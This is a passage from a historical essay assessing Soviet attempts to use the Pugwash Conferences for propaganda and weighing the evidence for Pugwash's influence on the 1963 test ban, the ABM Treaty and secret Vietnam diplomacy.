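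Sakharov also complained that some of his Soviet colleagues on foreign missions were telling Westerners that he opposed détente and arms-control agreements and had even allowed state secrets to leak. The complaint appears in his writings from Gorky, which the International League for Human Rights published as *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (1983). Sakharov in fact supported SALT II, the 1979 agreement to limit strategic weapons. He did not say that this happened at Pugwash meetings, but it is the kind of conduct his letter describes.

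He had spent twenty years in the Soviet weapons programme, regarded nuclear war as the greatest danger facing mankind and wanted disarmament, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as Cold War prejudice. He objected that scientists who could not criticise their own government could not honestly discuss where the danger came from.

### The propaganda charge

The best evidence that Moscow used Pugwash for propaganda concerns its efforts to influence the Soviet public. In the summer of 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested exploiting the growing international movement of scientists against nuclear tests. On 2 August the Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference of scientists in Moscow. By mid-August 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement that praised Pugwash and supported the latest Soviet proposal, a halt to tests without inspection.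 In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where the chemist Nikolai Semenov said he was happy that the government shared their view of nuclear weapons. Western scientists only had to attend Pugwash and agree on something that Soviet newspapers could quote, so the propaganda did not depend on anyone there being duped.

A later accusation from the United States Congress is harder to assess. Critics often repeat that in 1980 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence received a report that Soviet delegates were using Pugwash to promote propaganda. The most likely source is a set of hearings held that February, which the committee published as *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1980). As the title suggests, forgery was a central concern. The committee also released a CIA study, which U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks,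 Soviet Style* (1980) described as an account of bogus documents and other tricks meant to discredit the United States. Receiving a report does not mean the committee endorsed it, and forging documents is different from sending scientists abroad with instructions. But the narrow claim that Soviet delegates tried to use the conferences for propaganda is correct, since the 1958 directives for Kitzbühel contain the word "propaganda".

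The argument revived when Rotblat and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Eric Breindel, editorial-page editor of the *New York Post*, attacked the award in a *Weekly Standard* article, *Pugwashing the Truth* (1995). He quoted Pierre Lellouche, a French member of parliament and former adviser to Jacques Chirac, who was "perfectly scandalized" and regarded Pugwash as a Soviet propaganda tool. Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official under Reagan, said more cautiously that most participants might have been dupes and so "unwitting tools of the Kremlin". Lellouche may have been right, but he had another reason to resent the award, because the Nobel committee had presented it partly as a protest against French and Chinese nuclear tests.

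Breindel's main evidence was that Pugwash always seemed to side with Moscow, as when it campaigned against Reagan's plan for space-based missile defences and condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. But people can agree with Moscow without taking orders from it, and many Americans with no connection to Pugwash opposed Reagan's plan. Pugwash also did not always side with Moscow. The first conference judged the radiation hazard from past tests to be small, which was of little help to a Soviet campaign against testing, and Topchiev's complaints about Szilard show that Soviet officials heard views they rejected. Breindel himself conceded that only Soviet documents or surviving participants could reveal whether Moscow had created or nurtured Pugwash. Documents that have emerged since then show Soviet officials trying to steer a project that others had started.

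Phyllis Schlafly, an American conservative activist, went further in *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash* (1995), calling the conferences' output disinformation in "egghead lingo" and summing up its message as "better red than dead". She objected that Wiesner had urged the Soviets in 1960 to harden their missile sites to survive a surprise attack, and that Pugwash participants had promoted nuclear parity as a source of stability. But this reasoning belongs to the American theory of deterrence, in which each side is safer if neither can disarm the other by striking first. It was close to the balance of terror that Topchiev had reported with distaste to the Central Committee the year before Wiesner's advice. Schlafly may have been right that the theory was dangerous, but "Soviet disinformation" is an odd description of an American theory.

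### How Pugwash responded to Soviet actions

Pugwash's conduct when Moscow was plainly at fault is a fairer test of the charge. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union broke a pause in nuclear testing that the three original nuclear powers had observed for almost three years. Within days Pugwash opened the first of two conferences at Stowe, Vermont. The Soviet delegates of 1959 had orders to demand a permanent end to tests, so it is easy to accuse Moscow of hypocrisy. Olšáková argues that Soviet support for Western peace initiatives in 1960 and 1961 must be understood in light of the coming tests. This argument is less convincing for the Moscow conference, which Topchiev had proposed in October 1959, nearly two years before the tests resumed.

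Going ahead with the Stowe conference was consistent with what Russell had done three years earlier. In September 1958, ten days after Pugwash presented its declaration in Vienna, Khrushchev abandoned his unilateral halt to testing. The Americans and British had continued testing all summer. Russell responded by trying to persuade Topchiev that another conference might help. A critic might call this indulgence, while a defender might reply that Pugwash existed to keep rivals in contact. Some Soviet scientists did object to the tests. Sakharov clashed with Khrushchev over testing in 1961, but he did so from inside the weapons programme. A delegate who had said the same in Vermont would have taken a much greater risk.

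The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 was a harder test, because the victims included leading members of Pugwash. The Continuing Committee and the full conference met in Nice less than three weeks later. Moscow had ordered Šorm and the microbiologist Ivan Málek, who sat on the committee, to stay in Prague, and Němec came instead. The agenda listed the invasion only as one subject for a working group on current problems, but there Němec defended his country's reforms and appealed against armed intervention in the affairs of sovereign states. He had ties to Soviet intelligence, so his criticism of the invasion suggests that agents did not always say what Moscow wanted.

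At the October 1969 conference in Sochi, in the Soviet Union, Němec this time asked the committee not to discuss Czechoslovakia as a separate item, because doing so "would not help". He may have been following orders, but he may also have been right, since the authorities were already punishing his colleagues. Šorm lost his influence, the head of the European security group emigrated to France, and most members of the Czechoslovak committee could no longer get permission to travel. Pugwash kept its contacts with Moscow but lost one of its liveliest national groups. Its statements on the American war in Vietnam, by contrast, had been growing sharper since 1965, which lends weight to Sakharov's complaint about double standards.

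Critics found a similar case in 1982, when Pugwash met in Warsaw months after the Polish government had imposed martial law and suspended the trade union Solidarity. According to Breindel, the governing body rejected proposals to move the meeting and to issue a statement distancing Pugwash from the repression. In its Warsaw declaration, Pugwash (1982) said that disarmament was technically possible and that only political will was lacking. Whatever the scientists had intended, they had provided a respectable text to a government that was imprisoning its opponents, and the government then circulated it as an official document at the disarmament negotiations in Geneva.

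### Delegates and organisation

Moscow could choose, instruct and recall delegates from the communist countries, but it had no such power over the Western members. When Málek fell from favour, the Polish scientist Maciej Nałęcz took his seat on the Continuing Committee, and Poland replaced Czechoslovakia as Moscow's preferred partner. After the U-2 incident in May 1960, Topchiev wrote to all the Western members to encourage public statements against American policy. Rabinowitch replied that everyone was unhappy about the setback to relations, but he blamed it on "the shooting down of an American observation plane" rather than on American policy.

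Moscow could influence Pugwash without a majority. The meetings were pointless without Soviet scientists, and organisers knew that the party could keep them at home. This could make Western organisers cautious about subjects such as Czechoslovakia even when nobody ordered them to be. The Americans had some of the same leverage, but no single authority in Washington could withdraw every American scientist.

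In his 1998 Bertrand Russell Peace Lecture, Rotblat defended the Soviet participants, saying that a few had obviously come to push the party line but that the majority were genuine scientists and behaved as such. He was right about their qualifications. The Soviet delegation in 1960 included Kapitsa, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the new head of the Institute of Atomic Energy. But a genuine scientist could also be under orders, and Topchiev does not fit neatly into either of Rotblat's groups, since he was a chemist, a party official and a sincere advocate of East-West contact.

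Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist who attended several conferences, accepted more of the critics' case. Lüscher recounts that Weisskopf wrote in his memoirs that Soviet delegates always spoke for their government, whereas Western scientists could give their own opinions. He considered this an advantage because the delegates' closeness to power gave Western scientists direct access to Soviet policy-making. Weisskopf and Sakharov agreed that the Soviet delegates spoke for their government but disagreed about whether it mattered. A trusted functionary was better than an independent professor for passing a proposal to Khrushchev, but much less useful for an honest discussion of Khrushchev's mistakes.

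The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has turned Weisskopf's observation into a general argument, which he calls the paradox of state strength. A highly centralised state gives outsiders very few ways to reach its leaders, so most of their ideas have no effect. But if the leader hears an idea and likes it, he can impose it on the whole government, which a president facing Congress and rival agencies often cannot do. Evangelista's commentary in Kraft and Sachse describes how the Soviet Foreign Ministry at first much preferred openly pro-communist organisations to Pugwash, but Khrushchev, whom Szilard had won over, overruled it. This concentration of power also made outsiders' access fragile. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, Moscow became much less tolerant of independent projects among its allies, and the Czechoslovak scientists had no one else to appeal to.

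## Whether its influence on arms control was overstated

Soviet scientists' access to their leaders gave Pugwash a chance to influence policy, but it does not prove that Pugwash did so. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) describes the conferences as "widely credited with laying the foundations" of major Cold War treaties, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the ABM Treaty. Sceptics reply that governments signed these treaties for their own reasons. The dispute is about what would have been different without Pugwash. To demonstrate its influence, a historian would have to trace an idea from a Pugwash meeting to a participant who took it to his government, then to a change of policy, and rule out other explanations for the change.

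### What the famous witnesses knew

Supporters often rely on testimony from well-known people. They say that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, credited Pugwash with a part in the 1963 test ban. Oppenheimer knew many of the scientists and could judge how their thinking had changed. But he had lost his security clearance in 1954, so he had no inside knowledge of how Kennedy or Khrushchev reached their decisions.

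Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, said that PENNSYLVANIA, a secret contact with North Vietnam that grew out of a Pugwash meeting, laid the groundwork for the negotiations that ended the Vietnam War. He had followed the contact from Washington and knew what President Johnson had authorised, but not what North Vietnam's leaders were thinking, and he left office before formal talks began.

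In *Pugwash literature review* (2019), Rubinson reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons, especially his advisers Georgi Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov. The account comes from Rotblat, whom the remark complimented. Gorbachev knew his own opinions best, but he could not easily have known where these advisers got their ideas. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, writes that Arbatov learned about "non-offensive defence", arming a country to resist an invasion but not to launch one, from Pugwash participants around the Dane Anders Boserup. But Arbatov also sat on the Palme Commission, an international panel that popularised similar thinking in 1982, and Velikhov often met the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel outside Pugwash.

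Rotblat thought the influence went back further. He told the sociologist Metta Spencer that years of discussion with senior Soviet figures had influenced Yuri Andropov, Gorbachev's patron, and he cited Arbatov as a source (Spencer 1996, *The impact of Pugwash*). He said he did not want to be immodest, but he did not think Pugwash should be too modest either.

The longest list of achievements came from Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet group after Topchiev. In 1972 he said that governments had used proposals examined at Pugwash in working out the test ban, the non-proliferation treaty, the ABM Treaty, the ban on biological weapons and several other agreements. Spencer, a long-standing member of the Canadian group, knows of no independent proof for most of these, though she considers the evidence on the ABM Treaty abundant. Evangelista and colleagues mention a report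 that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972 to persuade the Soviet government to go on supporting Pugwash. The list seems likely to come from that report, in which case he had a strong reason to make it long.

### The 1963 test ban

From 1958 onwards, negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests repeatedly ran into the problem that seismographs outside the Soviet Union could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviets regarded as spies.

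In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at the London conference jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", which would record tremors on each side's territory and reduce the need for inspectors. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The timing suggests that the Pugwash proposal helped, though an American government panel had already recommended unmanned stations in 1959. Khrushchev also had a new reason to make concessions, because the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to war in October.

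The proposal got no further. Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections and later seven, and Khrushchev would not go above three. He felt cheated because he believed the Americans had indicated that a few would be enough. This belief came from conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean and apparently also from one between Wiesner and a Soviet scientist, so informal contact may have contributed to the kind of misunderstanding it was supposed to clear up.

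The treaty that the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 provided for neither black boxes nor inspections. It did not need them because it left underground tests legal. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), the signatories sought "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", which a government could achieve by moving its tests underground. The Americans and British had offered this kind of limited ban in August 1962, a week before the London conference opened. Khrushchev rejected it then but accepted it the following summer. Pugwash's best-documented contribution was therefore to the comprehensive ban that failed, and it does little to explain why Khrushchev changed his mind about the limited one.

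Norman Cousins, the editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, has a stronger claim to have helped with that. He was not a scientist but a campaigner against nuclear tests, and acted as a go-between for Kennedy, Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII. In April 1963 he visited Khrushchev on the Black Sea and heard his complaint about the inspections. Back in Washington, he urged Kennedy to make a fresh start with a conciliatory speech. Kennedy gave one at American University on 10 June, within two months of Cousins's visit, announcing talks in Moscow and a halt to American tests in the atmosphere. But much of this account, too, comes from Cousins himself, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were writing to Khrushchev during the same weeks to propose sending envoys.

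Public pressure mattered as well. Spencer attributes the treaty largely to the missile crisis and the "Ban the Bomb" marches. The historian John Krige, a reviewer in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, notes that the State Department's own short history links the treaty's origins to public concern about fallout, and he suggests looking there for Pugwash's influence. That is reasonable, but Pugwash would have to share the credit. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* recounts how many American scientists campaigned for a test ban through petitions, newspapers and meetings with officials.

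### The ABM Treaty

The case that Pugwash influenced the ABM Treaty is much stronger. Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to destroy incoming warheads. By the early 1960s some American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If one side built them, the other would add warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side might also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would cope better with retaliation from a damaged enemy than with a full attack.

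In January 1964 two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Soviet participants found it strange, because their country was building missile defences and defending one's own cities seemed plainly a good thing. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani's case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines what happened next, drawing mainly on *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's 1999 book about transnational campaigners and Soviet policy. Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical in January but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings.

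*Physics Today*'s *Arms Control Physics* likewise credits Millionshchikov and another physicist, Lev Artsimovich, with helping to persuade their government after conversations in 1964. The article's source is a footnote by Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. He was in a better position to hear what Soviet negotiators said than to know who had persuaded their superiors.

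The scientists did not win over the Soviet leadership quickly. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara put the case against missile defence to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, who angrily rejected it. That same year, a leading Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed openly about missile defence at a Pugwash conference, and Rani reports that this caught the attention of political leaders. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that had grown out of Pugwash. Official talks began in 1969, and the two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each two ABM sites, a limit they later reduced to one.

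Evidence is missing on what the scientists told Brezhnev and Kosygin, and on whether it mattered. Soviet negotiators came to use the American argument against ABM systems, but they may have done so to make agreement easier. Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials, as Kosygin did at Glassboro. The Soviet leaders wanted an arms-control success, their own ABM projects had disappointed them, and they had reason to fear a race against the American system that the Senate narrowly approved in 1969.

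A Soviet scientist could reach the same conclusion without Pugwash, as Sakharov did. He opposed missile defences in the late 1960s, long before he was able to attend a conference, and Spencer thinks he did not even realise that Artsimovich was a potential ally. According to Rani, Evangelista replies that the people who reached this conclusion on their own were unusually independent. This is partly persuasive, since Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy, was a more conventional figure and seems to have needed persuading in person.

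Rani grades the ABM evidence against six claims made for Track II diplomacy. The evidence is strong that the meetings changed participants' minds and built relationships between them. It is positive but weak that these changes of mind depended on the meetings, that the scientists then altered Soviet policy, and that they advanced solutions acceptable to both sides. Rani finds no positive evidence that Pugwash produced the new idea, which the Americans brought with them, or that the two governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their plans.

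Rani considers two explanations of the Soviet decision about equally likely. Either all the Soviet advisers had lost faith in missile defence and the leaders gave up something they thought useless, or some advisers still believed in it and the scientists' warnings were decisive. Rani nevertheless calls the treaty a "big win" for Track II diplomacy, and one reader pointed out the tension between these judgements. Replying to another reader, Rani said that Pugwash was not strictly necessary for the treaty but probably made a very significant contribution. That claim is more confident than the grades justify. Still, an even chance of having been decisive would be remarkable for an organisation that was always short of money.

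The German political scientist Kubbig (1998), using sources that scholars had not examined systematically, calls the scientists "icebreakers" but also stresses the conferences' limitations. In an earlier study of the ABM Treaty, which Kraft and Sachse quote, he described the conferences as "places for the exchange of scientific knowledge and information". That description fits the evidence better than calling them the source of the treaty.

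The treaty's own importance is also open to question. Rani thinks it improved relations between the superpowers but had only a small direct effect on the arms race. The Soviet stockpile continued to grow quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a full national defence.

### PENNSYLVANIA

In June 1967 Kissinger, who was then advising the State Department, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris where participants discussed how to start talks between Washington and Hanoi. One of them, the French microbiologist Herbert Marcovitch, was a friend of Raymond Aubrac, who had hosted the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh at his house in 1946. Marcovitch and Aubrac flew to Hanoi in July and met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who told them that talks could follow if the Americans stopped bombing the North.

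Kissinger passed this on to Washington. Johnson's government sent back an offer to stop the bombing if this would lead promptly to productive talks, assuming that Hanoi would not take military advantage of the pause. This was softer than the earlier American demand that Hanoi first reduce its own war effort. Johnson made the offer public in a speech at San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September.

The contact failed. American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily in August, just as the two Frenchmen were preparing to return, and North Vietnam refused them visas. For two months the Frenchmen passed messages to Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, who declined to meet Kissinger. In October Bo stopped seeing them too. Formal talks opened in Paris the following May, after the Tet Offensive had shaken American confidence in the war and Johnson had restricted the bombing. The peace agreement came only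 in January 1973.

McNamara's phrase about laying the groundwork is fair when applied to the San Antonio offer but overstated as an explanation of the peace. Still, this claim has the clearest chain of evidence of any made for Pugwash, because American officials recorded the messages as they passed. Pugwash provided a meeting at which Kissinger and Marcovitch could talk, but everything else depended on Aubrac's friendship with Ho, which had nothing to do with Pugwash.

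### Did Pugwash make nuclear weapons more acceptable?

Some critics object to the kind of influence Pugwash had. Rubinson argues in his work on American scientists that the arms controllers helped entrench nuclear deterrence and block a comprehensive test ban. They treated the ban as a technical problem of detection, which let its opponents keep demanding better detection. By accepting the limited treaty, they also helped calm the public alarm about fallout that had made a complete ban politically possible. The scientists could answer that Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on inspections and that the Senate might well have rejected a complete ban. They probably did more to make the limited treaty respectable than to prevent a complete ban.

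Japanese participants had made a related complaint in the 1960s. Akira Kurosaki's study of the Japanese group, which Evangelista and colleagues discuss, describes scientists who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and found that the Americans and Soviets started from deterrence. Some of them thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Their objection was reasonable, since the Manifesto called for the abolition of war itself. Evangelista adds that the Soviet participants did not accept deterrence at first either, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The ABM Treaty, Pugwash's most plausible success, depended on the Soviets accepting deterrence, because its purpose was to keep each country open to retaliation.

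Some insiders agreed with the critics. Ruth Adams, who helped run the first conference and twice edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in a 1995 interview that arms control did not repudiate nuclear weapons but was "a way of making them more acceptable" (Adams, *Reflections 1957-2003*). She still thought Pugwash had been right to work through officials in its early years, because otherwise probably nobody would have listened. Frank Barnaby, a physicist and former executive secretary of Pugwash, was harsher. In *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* (1987), he wrote that Pugwash was fading away with its goal of complete nuclear disarmament "totally unfulfilled". He also called it elitist, since only about 1,000 of the world's 2.5 million research scientists had ever attended.

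The charge that Pugwash entrenched deterrence is hard to reconcile with the charge that it achieved nothing. A critic can hold both only by arguing that Pugwash changed what respectable people were willing to discuss without changing any particular decision.

### How to measure influence

Much of the apparent agreement about Pugwash's importance comes from a small number of sources. In *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2019) judged that Rubinson's review made "a fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics, and noted that it quotes people closely involved in negotiating both treaties. Later summaries by others go further and say the review found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key part in enabling both treaties.

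Rubinson's review surveys what historians have written but does not newly test their claims. Rubinson notes that Pugwash's influence is hard to establish because of the conferences' privacy, complicated organisation and lack of a central archive. Rubinson says only that the 1980s "may have been" the high point of Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy, and credits the change in Gorbachev to the wider antinuclear movement, of which Pugwash was one part. Karnofsky warned that he had not reviewed a detailed case for Pugwash's impact, but the later summaries mostly omit this warning.

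Rani's study has a different weakness. It examines a single case, chosen because it looked like a success. A reader researching arms-control agreements warned that this was selecting on the outcome. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much such meetings could achieve at their best, not what they usually achieve. That is a legitimate aim, but the result is weak evidence of what the dozens of other conferences achieved.

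Spencer asked Adams for encounters that had influenced policy. Adams answered that the better question was what one could see over the years since 1957. She thought Pugwash had kept alive "a spirit of international community" among people who could not move freely, and that its worth became clear only when the Cold War was over. This may well be true of the participants, and the Americans' persuasion of Millionshchikov depended on contact of that kind. But as a claim about policy it is almost impossible to test, because any later improvement in relations can count in its favour.

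Kraft and Sachse offer measures that are easier to check. They call Pugwash's influence on policy a "thorny question" and ask how its scientists built trust across the Cold War divide and made the conferences a channel that governments were willing to use. They also cite the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who compared Pugwash to a switchboard because it connected people who otherwise had no contact with each other. By these standards Pugwash did well. The American and British governments at first shunned the meetings but later sent advisers, and Kissinger found a way to contact the North Vietnamese government through a Pugwash colleague.

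But a government may use a channel without learning anything from it. Kraft (2018) acknowledges that historians still know "remarkably little" about the impact of groups like Pugwash. For the ABM Treaty, the most helpful evidence would be records of the advice Brezhnev and Kosygin received before they decided to negotiate, but very few of these have come to light.
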